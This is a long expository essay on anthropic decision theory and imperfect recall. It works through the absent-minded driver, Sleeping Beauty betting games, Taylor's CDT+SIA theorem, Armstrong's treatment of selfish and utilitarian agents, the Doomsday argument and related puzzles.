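Let *p* be the chance that he continues at any exit he comes to. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), and he passes both exits with probability *p*². The plan is therefore worth

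4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. *Application of the EWL protocol to decision problems with imperfect recall* (2010), which extends the problem to quantum strategies, notes that the driver has to randomize on the road. If he tosses a coin before leaving to choose between "always exit" and "always continue", he can't expect more than 1, because neither plan gets him home.

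Battigalli (1997) describes the paradox that Piccione and Rubinstein found. When the driver reaches an exit, he may want to abandon the plan that was best at the start, even though his preferences over outcomes never change. If he follows that plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3. SIA weights each exit by how often he can expect to be there, so his credence is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5 that he is at the first exit and 2/5 that he is at the second.

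Now let him reconsider *p*, on the assumption that he will use the new value here and at any exit still to come. If he is at the first exit, the rest of his trip is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. His expected payoff is

(3/5)(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (2/5)(4 − 3*p*).

This is 8/5 at *p* = 2/3 and rises to 9/5 at *p* = 1/3, so he seems to have a good reason to exit more often than he planned. But if he reasons this way at every exit, he will continue with probability 1/3 each time, and that plan is worth only 1.

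Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, that the driver is evaluating a choice he doesn't have. He can decide only what to do at the exit where he is, although he can expect to act the same way at the other exit because he is in the same state of mind at both. He should therefore hold the plan fixed at the other exit and ask whether to depart from it at this one.

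If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second. If he continues from the first exit, he reaches the second and follows the plan, for an expected payoff of (1/3) · 4 + (2/3) · 1 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1.

| Act now | First exit (credence 3/5) | Second exit (credence 2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

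He is indifferent, so he is willing to let chance decide, as the plan requires. He would not be willing to follow any other plan. If he expected always to exit, he would be sure he was at the first exit and would rather continue once and then go home. If he expected always to continue, he would give each exit a credence of 1/2, so exiting would be worth 2 and continuing only 1.

He expects 8/5 on the road, though the plan was worth only 4/3 at the start and he has had no good news since. The 4/3 is an average over trips, while the 8/5 is an average over the exits he comes to. Longer trips count twice in the second average because they include two exits, and in this problem they are also better, so the second average is higher.

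### Why the best policy survives the check

The driver's indifference is an instance of a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). A memoryless Cartesian environment is a process that moves from state to state. In each state the agent receives an observation and picks an action, possibly at random, and the action affects the next state. The agent's choice can depend only on its current observation. The final state determines the payoff. Taylor assumes the expected number of steps is finite.

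The theorem is that if a policy has the highest expected payoff in such an environment, then every action it ever uses is the best act by CDT with SIA credences, given that the agent follows the same policy everywhere else. To prove it, Taylor considers a small change that makes the agent take action *b* slightly more often on some observation and action *a* slightly less often. For a very small change, the effect on the expected payoff is the sum of the effects of switching at one place at a time. Each place is weighted by the number of times the agent can expect to be there, and SIA credences are proportional to those numbers. So if *b* were better than *a* by CDT with SIA credences, a small shift towards *b* would improve the policy, and the policy couldn't have been the best.

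The driver's numbers fit this exactly. If he continues with probability *p*, his SIA credences are 1/(1 + *p*) for the first exit and *p*/(1 + *p*) for the second. Continuing now is then better than exiting now by

(4 − 6*p*) / (1 + *p*).

The numerator is the rate at which the plan's value, 4*p* − 3*p*², rises as *p* increases. The denominator is the number of exits he can expect to reach. The numerator and the whole fraction are both zero at *p* = 2/3.

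Readers of Taylor's post pointed out that Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved a similar result in a 1997 paper. Taylor adds that the environments also cover some problems in which a predictor runs a copy of the agent. In counterfactual mugging, for example, if Omega predicts by simulating your response to a request for $100, you may be the simulation when you receive the request. You are equally likely to be the real person after tails, whose payment costs $100, and the simulated one after heads, whose payment brings in $10,000. For a CDT follower who uses SIA and wants the real person to do well, paying is worth ½ · (−$100) + ½ · $10,000 = $4,950, the same figure the policy formula gave.

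As *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019) explains, an updating agent can act like an updateless one in these cases only if it can still suspect, after receiving an observation, that it is in a simulation and the observation is false. An agent that is certain the coin really landed tails doesn't have this reason to pay. The theorem also doesn't cover a predictor that works out the agent's response without creating anything that could have the agent's observations. Taylor leaves open how to deal with cases in which the agent simulates the predictor instead.

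### Policies that pass the check and still do badly

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false, because Beauty can get stuck in a poor equilibrium with herself, like the two copies pressing buttons in different rooms. Suppose there is no coin, and Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday with no memory of any other waking. Each time, she presses button A or B. She gets £1 in total if she presses A both times, £2 if she presses B both times, and nothing if she presses different buttons.

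A CDT follower whose policy is always to press A will keep to it, whatever her credence about the day. This policy passes the check but earns only half what she could have earned. A worse policy also passes. If she presses A with probability 2/3, then pressing A now is worth (2/3) · £1 and pressing B now is worth (1/3) · £2. Since these are equal, she has no reason to change, but she earns only 67p on average.

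An updateless Beauty presses B, and so does a follower of EDT.

James Shaw designed a coin game in which halfers seem to choose better than thirders. In the paper that proposes paying Beauty in chocolate, Conitzer defends thirders with a similar but simpler game, Three Awakenings, which has no coin. Beauty wakes on three days and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times.

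Suppose Beauty follows CDT and is sure that her choices on the other two days match each other. If both are Left, pressing Right now raises her total from $200 to $300. If both are Right, it raises her total from $0 to $100. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, when she could have had $200 by always pressing Left. Halfers and thirders have nothing to disagree about here, so a wrong credence can't explain the poor result.

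Taylor's theorem still holds in this game, but the best policy is a random one. If Beauty presses Right with a probability of about 0.146 at each waking, her expected payoff is about $221, and she is indifferent between the buttons each time. Conitzer's Beauty assumes that the other two choices match, which rules out the beliefs she would need to follow this policy.

Dai gave a more pointed example in the discussion of *CDT=EDT=UDT*. The driver now gets 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for passing both, so he should clearly continue every time. But if he expects always to exit, he is sure that he is at the first exit. He reasons that if he continued, he would take the second exit and get 0, so he exits and gets 1. Dai found this reasoning obviously crazy and noted that even the first version of updateless decision theory avoids it. The post had equated CDT using SIA with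 that version, and its author added a correction.

The failures all come from interactions between the agent's acts. In the coupon game, the value of buying one coupon doesn't depend on whether Beauty buys the other, so a CDT thirder can choose each purchase separately and still do as well as the best policy.

### Evidential theory and double halfing

A double halfer who follows EDT does better than a CDT thirder in such games. When she makes an observation, she rules out the possible histories of the world in which she never makes it and keeps the others in proportion to their prior probabilities, regardless of how often the observation occurs in each. She then evaluates an action by considering what would follow if she took it *every* time she made this observation.

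Caspar Oesterheld worked this through for the absent-minded driver, in reply to Dai. The driver divides the probability of each history equally among the exits he reaches in it. If he continues once and then exits, he gives half of *p*(1 − *p*) to being at the first exit and half to being at the second. The payoff is 4 at both, so the two halves together contribute 4*p*(1 − *p*), as before. His expected payoff on the road is therefore 4*p* − 3*p*², the same as before he set off, and he chooses *p* = 2/3. Dai asked whether splitting the probability and then recombining it had any significance. Oesterheld answered that its only purpose is to give EDT the self-locating beliefs that people expect it to have.

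The general results come from Oesterheld and Conitzer's work on whether choices made in the middle of a problem can agree with the best plan made beforehand. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove the main ones again in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. A best policy passes the test of EDT with double halfing, and any policy that passes that test also passes the test of CDT with thirding, but neither converse holds.

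One of their games shows both gaps. The player may make two different observations. After the first, she chooses L with probability *l*, R with probability *r*, or otherwise C. After the second, she chooses X with probability *x*, or otherwise Y. Her expected payoff is 5*lrx* + *r*(1 − *x*).

| Policy | Expected payoff | Would a CDT thirder keep to it? | Would an EDT double halfer keep to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
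| Always C, then X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Always R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| L or R with equal chances, then X | 5/4 | Yes | Yes |

Winning the 5 requires playing L at one point and R at another, so a CDT thirder who always chooses C gains nothing from a single departure and keeps choosing C. An EDT double halfer considers changing her choice on every occasion of this kind and sees that an even mixture of L and R would be worth 5/4. But she gets stuck at the policy of R and then Y, because with Y fixed she can do no better than R, and with R fixed switching to X would lose her the 1. To reach 5/4, she has to change her choices on both observations together, as Dai's UDT1.1 does when it compares whole policies.

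The EDT double halfer can't get stuck in this way when there is only one possible observation. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) shows that her test then picks out exactly the best policies. The coupon game and the driver's problem each have only one possible observation, so in both she always chooses as an updateless agent would. If no observation can occur twice in the same history, her test is the same as the CDT thirder's.

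### Conitzer's coloured rooms

Tewolde and colleagues assume that an EDT follower who considers changing what she does on one observation expects to behave as before on every other. Conitzer's Dutch book exploits a follower who doesn't expect this. In it, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again without remembering any other waking. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

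Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. At each waking in a white or black room, he offers a second bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's. He offers her nothing in a grey room. The table shows her net gains if she accepts every bet.

| Monday's room | Tuesday's room | First bet | Second bet | Total |
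|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black | White | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

The first bet is a good one, worth 1 on average. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three of the four rows are still possible, and each contains one white room out of two, so halfers and thirders both give each row a credence of 1/3. The probability that Tuesday's room is the opposite colour is therefore 2/3. A CDT follower values the second bet at (2/3) · 33 = 22, less than it costs, and declines it.

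An EDT follower notices that black and white play exactly the same part in the experiment, so accepting in a white room is strong evidence that she also accepts in a black one. She thus expects to gain 18 with probability 2/3 and lose 24 with probability 1/3, for an expected gain of 12 − 8 = 4. She accepts, and by the same reasoning she accepts in a black room. She loses 2 however the coins land, whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

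Her mistake is to count only some of the consequences of accepting in black rooms. When she sees a white room, she rules out the row in which Monday is black and Tuesday is grey, which is the only row where accepting in a black room loses money. An updateless agent also knows that it will act the same way in white and black rooms, but it keeps all four rows. It calculates that a policy of accepting the second bet is worth ½ · 18 − ½ · 24 = −3, so it declines.

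An EDT follower avoids the loss if she treats her choice as evidence only about occasions when she has exactly the same observation. The second bet is then worth (2/3) · 9 − (1/3) · 24 = −2 to her, so she also declines it. Oesterheld uses this restriction to argue that EDT matches the best policy, and acknowledges that the result fails without it. But the restriction is hard to defend on EDT's own terms. The follower's choices in the white and black rooms are correlated, and EDT's reason for taking one box in Newcomb's problem was that an agent shouldn't ignore such correlations.

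*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that double halfing agrees with the best policy only when agents act alike if and only if they have the same evidence, and each cares about the others' payoffs as much as its own. Its author accepts EDT but concludes that this agreement alone can't justify double halfing, even for followers of EDT, because it breaks down in realistic cases. That conclusion is sound for credences, but it doesn't affect updateless agents, who don't rely on the agreement.

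### How hard the best policy is to find

But those agents have to find the best policy, which is harder than passing a local check. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes the task as equivalent to maximizing a polynomial whose variables are the probabilities of the agent's actions. The driver's polynomial, 4*p* − 3*p*², has one variable and a single peak. Problems with more observations and longer histories can have many variables and peaks.

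Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Tewolde and colleagues show that it remains hard with a single observation and at most three moves in a row. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff in every case. With perfect memory, the corresponding problem can be solved efficiently.

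A player who forgets faces the same difficulty as teammates who share a goal but can't pool what they know, such as bridge partners during the bidding. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) therefore treats the two problems together. Tewolde and colleagues also have AI systems in mind. A company may run one program on many phones that can't communicate during the day, or a program may have to delete private data that it used for an earlier decision.

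Policies that pass the CDT thirder's test are easier to find. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that every game with imperfect recall has at least one, even with several players. Lambert, Marple and Shoham had reached a similar result in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018) by developing Piccione and Rubinstein's approach. By contrast, some games between forgetful players have no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies where no player could do better by changing their whole policy.

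According to Tewolde and colleagues, the policies that pass are exactly the points where a small change brings no first-order improvement, so one can look for them by starting with any policy and repeatedly adjusting it in whichever direction raises the payoff fastest. This may take very many steps, and it may end at a policy that beats those close to it but is not the best overall. In Dai's version of the driver's problem, continuing with probability *p* is worth 1 − *p* + 2*p*², which falls until *p* = 1/4 and then rises. A driver who improves his plan step by step ends up always exiting, for a payoff of 1, if he starts with *p* below 1/4, and always continuing, for a payoff of 2, if he starts above it.

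In the original problem he would reach the best plan from any starting point, because 4*p* − 3*p*² is concave, meaning that its slope decreases as *p* increases. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) develops methods for recognizing games with this property. Under imperfect recall, even checking whether a game has it is computationally hard.

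## How the right bet depends on what the agent cares about

The prices in the coupon game depended on Beauty caring about her total money from all her wakings. Memory loss makes this aim less obvious. If she won't remember Monday, she may see no reason to give up a chocolate that day to have three on Tuesday. The two people in the incubator's rooms may care even less about each other, since they have never met.

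Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which he first presented in 2011 and revised in 2017, centres on an agent's aims. He describes it as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory. Agents who follow it use the probabilities an outsider would give the coin and take linked decisions into account. Two such agents always agree on the probabilities, so if they pay different prices in the same situation, they must want different things.

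### Three principles

For identical agents, Armstrong derives the bets from three principles, starting with the one he finds most intuitive.

The first is consistency over time. An agent can commit to a future decision unless she will later forget the commitment or have different preferences. Beauty can therefore commit on Sunday to decisions for both Monday and Tuesday, but on Monday she can't commit to a decision for Tuesday, because the drug will make her forget it. People whose preferences change predictably can be exploited by anyone who trades with them before and after the change, which gives them a reason to keep their commitments.

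The next principle, the irrelevance of outside details, is that how a problem came about makes no difference to the right choice. Suppose a second drug has removed Beauty's memories of her life before Monday, but not her knowledge of the experiment. While she decides about the coupon, the researchers offer to restore those memories for a fee. She has no reason to pay, because nothing she would remember bears on the decision. This principle extends the results to the incubator, where nobody existed on Sunday to make a commitment. The people in the rooms should act as they would if they were copies of an earlier Beauty.

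The last principle is the irrelevance of inside details. Two problems call for the same decision if they have the same set-up, the same possible linked decisions, and the same utility for each agent under each of those decisions. The linked decisions do not include one copy buying while the other declines. A follower of CDT could object that this assumes the evidential view from the start. Armstrong replies that any agent would want other agents, including her own future copies, to behave this way, so selfish agents could treat the principle as a deal that benefits them all. He needs the principle only for selfish agents.

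### Adding and averaging

Suppose Beauty is devoted to an impersonal cause, such as making paperclips, and gives it all her money. If the coin lands tails, both purchases help the cause, so on Sunday she wants her later selves to buy at any price below 2/3, as in the original coupon game. Her later selves do so because her decisions are consistent over time.

A total utilitarian, who wants the sum of everyone's wellbeing to be as high as possible, pays the same price. After tails, two people are each better off by 1 − *x*, and she adds the gains together. She doesn't have to care about the whole world for this result. It is enough that she values all her copies equally, even if she would begrudge Cinderella a chocolate. (If she does care about everyone, the seller has to be an unconscious machine, or she would count the seller's profits too.)

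An average utilitarian wants to maximize average wellbeing. If she averages only over her copies, buying changes the average by −*x* after heads and by 1 − *x* after tails, since a second copy making the same purchase leaves the average unchanged. Her expected gain is ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*, so she will pay up to 1/2.

*Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (Armstrong, 2011) gives a case that suits this aim, though the aim may look unnatural for a single person on two days. Beauty takes her winnings and losses in chocolate, which she eats immediately, and she wakes for good a week later. Because of the drug, she remembers only one helping, even if the coin landed tails. If she values remembered pleasure, the forgotten helping is worth nothing to her.

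The Dutch-book arguments for thirding also depend on this choice. Armstrong points out that they make an implicit assumption about how much each waking Beauty values the others. If a bookmaker takes a pound from her on each of two days, she counts the loss as two pounds only if she adds the two days' losses together.

The average utilitarian's price also depends on whom she includes in the average. Suppose she includes *n* outsiders, who exist however the coin lands and never buy a coupon. There are then 1 + *n* people after heads and 2 + *n* after tails, so buying changes the average by

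½ · 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + *n*) − ½ · *x*/(1 + *n*)

in expectation. This is zero when *x* = (2 + 2*n*)/(4 + 3*n*). The price is 1/2 with no outsiders, about 0.57 with one, and about 0.64 with eight. It approaches 2/3 as *n* grows, because one extra person hardly changes the size of a large population, and averaging then ranks the options almost exactly as adding does.

SSA has a similar problem, because its results depend on which group of observers, or reference class, you choose. Suppose the class includes the same eight outsiders. The chance that a random member is in one of the rooms is 1/9 after heads and 2/10 after tails. If you find yourself in a room, your credence in tails should therefore be (1/5)/(1/9 + 1/5) = 9/14, or about 0.64. This equals the average utilitarian's price with eight outsiders, and the two match for every other *n*.

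Armstrong notes that what a believer in SSA should think depends on her reference class, much as what an average utilitarian should do depends on the population she cares about. The second dependence is easier to accept. It is strange for someone's opinion about a coin to vary with the number of strangers she counts as observers like herself, whereas an average utilitarian has at least chosen an aim that involves those strangers. Even so, their influence on her choices is a familiar objection to average utilitarianism.

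### The Doomsday argument as a bet

Brandon Carter and W. H. McCrea published the Doomsday argument in 1983. In its simplest form, it applies SSA to everyone who will ever live. A random human would be more likely to live this early in history if humanity died out soon, because the total number of people would be much smaller than if it lasted. Your early place is therefore supposed to be evidence that humanity will die out soon, in addition to whatever you know about threats such as wars and asteroids.

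Suppose humanity survives with probability 1/2. If it does, ten people will ever live. Otherwise, the first human will be the only one. Under SSA, the chance of being the first human is 1/10 if humanity survives and 1 if it doesn't. Someone who knows she is the first should therefore lower her credence in survival from 1/2 to (1/20)/(1/20 + 1/2) = 1/11.

Armstrong turns the argument into a choice between two free coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives. The other pays £1 if an unrelated event happens, say a fair coin landing heads. An average utilitarian divides each pound by the number of people who ever live:

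- the survival coupon is worth ½ · (1/10) = 0.05
- the coin coupon is worth ½ · (½ · 1/10 + ½ · 1) = 0.275

She therefore much prefers the coin coupon, although the two are equally likely to pay. A pound raises the average more when there are fewer people. Her valuations are in the ratio 2 to 11, which is also the ratio between the credences SSA recommends, 1/11 in survival and 1/2 in the coin. She has used a probability of 1/2 for survival throughout, though someone watching her choose might think she expected doom. A total utilitarian would value both coupons at 50p.

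Armstrong concludes that the apparent fear of extinction is a quirk of averaging and gives nobody a reason to expect extinction sooner than the objective risks warrant. This answers the argument as a guide to action. But someone who only wants to know how long humanity is likely to last is asking for a probability, which can't depend on how she feels about averages.

In *Doomsday and objective chance*, Thomas (2021) answers that person directly. He starts with David Lewis's Principal Principle, the rule that your credence in an event should normally equal its objective chance if you know it. The rule runs into difficulty when you don't know who you are or what time it is, so Thomas applies it only conditional on a hypothesis that picks out exactly one person and time in every world you still consider possible. In the small example, "I am the first human" is such a hypothesis. Given this,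 your credence in survival should equal the chance of survival, 1/2, so being early is no evidence of doom.

The same rule supports thirders when applied to Beauty. "It is Monday" picks out one waking in each world, so heads-Monday and tails-Monday must be equally likely. "It is Monday if the coin landed heads and Tuesday if it landed tails" also picks out one waking in each, so heads-Monday and tails-Tuesday must be equally likely. Each of the three possibilities therefore has probability 1/3. Thomas and Armstrong both reject the Doomsday argument, but Thomas has to take a side in the dispute about credences to do so.

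### Sleeping Beauty and Snow White

Selfish copies each want everything for "me", so their aims conflict even though they describe them in the same words. Two nationalists who each believe in "my country, right or wrong" conflict in the same way. Because the copies disagree about which outcomes are better, the principle of consistency over time doesn't apply to them, and Armstrong has to use the irrelevance of inside details instead.

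He names the incubator's two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White to tell them apart. They are otherwise identical, and neither knows which she is. After heads, only one of them exists, and it is equally likely to be either. He then distinguishes two ways Sleeping Beauty could be selfish. If she is "physically" selfish, she cares only about the person who is physically her, so she doesn't care what happens in a world where Snow White exists in her place. If she is "psychologically" selfish, she still ignores Snow White when both exist, but after heads she cares about whichever of them exists, because that person has the same mind.

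The table shows what each outcome is worth to Sleeping Beauty if everyone who exists buys a coupon.

| World | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average over copies | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |

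The psychologically selfish column is the same as the average utilitarian's, so by the third principle the two agents pay the same price, 1/2. The physically selfish agent's expected gain is −¼*x* + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x*, which is half the total utilitarian's at every price. Halving all of an agent's utilities doesn't change her choices, so the physically selfish agent also pays 2/3.

| What the agent cares about | Expected gain from buying | Price | Principles needed |
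|---|---|---|---|
| An impersonal cause | 1 − (3/2)*x* | 2/3 | Consistency, plus outside details in the incubator |
| Total wellbeing | 1 − (3/2)*x* | 2/3 | The same |
| Average wellbeing of her copies | ½ − *x* | 1/2 | The same |
| Herself, physically | ½ − ¾*x* | 2/3 | The same, plus inside details |
| Herself, psychologically | ½ − *x* | 1/2 | The same, plus inside details |

The factor of one half does matter for agents with mixed aims. Someone who gives equal weight to the total and the average pays up to 60p. If she replaces the total with physical selfishness, she pays up to about 57p, because the bet's stakes are smaller under physical selfishness than under the total.

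### Linking agents who differ

All these agents know that their copies will decide as they do. To extend the theory to agents who aren't identical, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if two agents who both believe it will reach decisions that make it true.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two identical players believe that they will choose alike. Each compares joint cooperation with joint defection and cooperates, so the belief is self-confirming. If they instead believe that they will choose differently, each compares cooperating while the other defects with defecting while the other cooperates. Both then defect, so the belief is false.

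A follower of anthropic decision theory treats her decision as linked to that of any agent who would do the same. The link is self-confirming, meaning that it holds if both agents accept it. She then maximizes her expected utility given that link, using the probabilities an outsider would assign.

For example, suppose that Beauty and her copy are raising money for the same cause, but each has an independent 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than it pays, perhaps because she likes the colour. At 60p they can safely assume that they will choose alike, because both would then buy. At 68p making this assumption could make it false, because one who likes the colour would buy and one who doesn't would decline. If they don't make the assumption, each counts only her own coupon, and both decline at 68p whether or not they like the colour.

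Armstrong doesn't claim that this extension gives the ideal choice. Agents with different aims may prefer different linkings, and they would need to agree on how to divide the gains. He doesn't supply a method for doing so.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher as a bet

Bostrom used the story of the Presumptuous Philosopher to argue against SIA. The universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and physics gives no reason to favour either number. Physicists are about to run an experiment to find out, but a philosopher tells them that he already knows the answer, because SIA makes the larger universe a trillion trillion times as likely. He will bet at those odds, even against strong experimental evidence.

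Armstrong notes that this works only if the larger universe also contains more philosophers like the one deciding. If each universe had exactly one, the philosopher would be far more likely to exist in the larger universe, but an observer there would be far less likely to be him, and the two effects would cancel. So Armstrong puts one philosopher in the smaller universe and *N* = 10²⁴ in the larger, all of whom decide alike.

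A coupon pays £1 if the universe is the larger one. For a total utilitarian, buying it at £*x* is worth ½ · *N*(1 − *x*) − ½ · *x*, so he pays up to *N*/(*N* + 1), which is almost exactly £1. Even if an experiment gave a result a million times as likely in the smaller universe, he would bet on the larger one at odds of up to 10¹⁸ to one. Armstrong finds this no stranger than any other case in which a tiny chance of an immense benefit outweighs everything else. If the philosopher is right, a trillion trillion people win their bets, and he cares about all of them. Readers may still distrust expected utility at this scale, but the same doubt would apply to cases without copies.

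According to Armstrong, a selfish philosopher doesn't value the other winners' gains, so he bets at even odds. Having altruists among his colleagues doesn't change his bet. Even if he and an altruist believed they would choose alike, they would choose differently, so the belief that their choices are linked isn't self-confirming.

But a philosopher should bet at even odds only if he is psychologically selfish. If he is instead physically selfish and is one of *N* possible people, he is certain to exist in the larger universe and has one chance in *N* of existing in the smaller. Buying is then worth ½(1 − *x*) − (1/(2*N*))*x*, and his price is again *N*/(*N* + 1). He bets at the presumptuous odds without caring about anyone else, so altruism can't be what makes those odds reasonable. The paradox is resolved for selfish agents only if there is a good reason to treat psychological selfishness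 as the relevant kind.

### Who "me" is before the toss

The policy formula requires a utility for each world, assigned before the agent has observed anything. A selfish agent wants what is best for "me", but at that stage she has no observations to identify which person that is.

In a 2011 post, Armstrong recognized only one kind of selfish agent. He argued that she gains −*x* after heads and 1 − *x* after tails, like an average utilitarian, and so should pay 1/2. Dai objected in the discussion of the post with a case that involves no copying. A hundred people come in off the street, and someone tosses a coin. Ninety-nine of them hear the true result, and the other hears the opposite. If you hear "heads", a ticket that pays $1 on heads should obviously be worth up to 99 cents to you.

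Averaging over all hundred people gives that price. But if you average only over the people who might be you, those who heard "heads", you would pay only 50 cents, because they gain an average of 1 − *x* after heads and the one misinformed person loses *x* after tails. Armstrong's first reply was that the averaging must account for how much more often people hear "heads" when that is true. This restores the earlier price, but it uses the observation much as an updating agent would.

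*Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, by a forum member writing as Beluga, gives another argument against the price of 1/2. In its thought experiment, each of the incubator's two cells already contains a gnome before the toss, and the gnome adopts the aims of any person who appears in its cell. A person is certain to appear there after tails and has a 1/2 chance of appearing after heads. When the gnome sees someone, ordinary updating therefore gives tails a probability of 2/3, so the gnome advises a selfish person to pay up to 2/3. The person seems to have no reason to ignore this advice.

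For total utilitarians, the same reasoning gives 4/5, repeating the double counting from the coupon game. This is wrong because a total utilitarian cares about the person next door even in a world where her own cell is empty, and a gnome that waits until it sees someone in the cell leaves that world out. The argument for selfish people therefore depends on Beluga's view that a selfish person doesn't care what happens in a world where she doesn't exist, so leaving that world out does no harm.

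Beluga then argued the other side, on behalf of an egoist who won't pay more than 50 cents. The egoist would pay in counterfactual mugging because the person who loses $100 and the person who would have won $10,000 share a past, which makes both of them "me". She shares no past with a stranger who might have occupied the same cell had the coin landed differently, so she refuses to identify with that stranger.

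Another participant in the *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* discussion replied that someone who averages over the people she might be will change her price for no good reason. She pays 1/2 for the coupon while she doesn't know her cell, but would pay 2/3 if she learned that it was the first or that it was the second, even though the cell doesn't affect what the coupon pays.

Psychological selfishness, as the table defines it, avoids this inconsistency. A Sleeping Beauty who learns her name still counts the heads world where Snow White exists, so she still pays 1/2. She therefore turns down a 60p coupon even though she knows who she is, partly because of what Snow White would have lost by buying one in her place, which is an odd concern for a selfish person.

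Dai considered the problem more generally in *Where do selfish values come from?* and described three ways to design a selfish agent. The first agent's utility depends only on its own perceptions. The second has a fixed utility function over worlds that includes a detailed description of the agent from the start. The third begins by caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

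The first and third agents both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and both would want to change themselves if they foresaw such a case. Dai gives a simpler example of this for the first agent. The agent is about to become two copies, one of which will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. If the agent is equally likely to end up as either copy, then before the copying the first option is worth half a unit to it and the second is worth one, so it hopes the chooser will pick the second. Once the copies exist, the chooser is selfish in the same way as the original and takes the single unit.

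The second agent has no such conflict, but people can't be agents of that kind, since nobody is born with a description of herself in her brain. One reader suggested that a pointer would work instead of a description. A computer can store the position of a file without describing the file, and the position refers to the right data as long as it stays on that computer. This explains how a person can care about herself in daily life. But a pointer doesn't help an updateless agent in the incubator, because the agent has to score the policy before it knows which of two identical machines contains the pointer.

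An agent of the third kind that could edit itself would freeze its current values and so become the second kind. Dai points out that a person might instead decide that it was a mistake to let her values narrow with each observation, and try to undo the narrowing. If she restored the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. *Where do selfish values come from?* doesn't choose between these two responses, and suggests that selfishness may be as hard a philosophical problem as altruism.

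Armstrong thinks selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so. He also thinks philosophers should start from what a selfish person wants and let that determine who counts as her, but that they instead try to work out who counts as "me" first and then derive what she should want.

### Whether the dispute has only moved

The theory makes real progress when the agent cares about an impersonal cause, or about total or average wellbeing. These aims rank whole worlds, and people argue for and against them for reasons unrelated to Beauty, such as whether it is better for more happy people to exist. Once an agent has such an aim, a halfer and a thirder must give her the same advice about the coupon.

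For selfish agents, the choice between the two kinds of selfishness looks very much like the choice between SIA and SSA. A physically selfish agent sees herself as one possible person who might not have existed, and ignores the worlds where she doesn't. A psychologically selfish agent assumes that whoever exists after heads would have been her. A thirder and a halfer could defend their credences in the same two ways. Treating the question as one about values does change what would count as an answer, since two people can want different things without either being mistaken. But someone using the theory to find out what a selfish person should pay for a bet still has to choose between the two kinds of selfishness. Her ordinary preferences don't settle the choice, because she formed them in a life with one body and one past, where both kinds recommend the same acts.

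## When an updating agent bets against its own earlier plan

Even an agent whose aims are perfectly clear may want one thing before an observation and the opposite afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, described a case of this in 2009. Researchers toss a fair coin and make 20 copies of you. If it lands heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it lands tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red rooms. (Yudkowsky used an unknown digit of pi in place of the coin.)

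You wake in a green room. Twenty people wake whichever way the coin lands, so SIA and SSA give the same credence here, as long as SSA's reference class is all 20 copies. Green rooms are nine times as common after heads, so your credence in heads should now be 9/10.

The researchers then make the same offer to everyone in a green room. If they all accept, each person in a green room gets $1 and each person in a red room loses $3. You care equally about all 20 copies.

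| Coin | Green rooms | Red rooms | Total if everyone asked says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 18 × $1 | 2 × −$3 | +$12 |
| Tails | 2 × $1 | 18 × −$3 | −$52 |

With your new credence, saying yes looks worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60. Before the experiment, a policy of saying yes in green rooms was worth 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20. You would have wanted your copies to refuse, but now that you are one of them, you want to accept.

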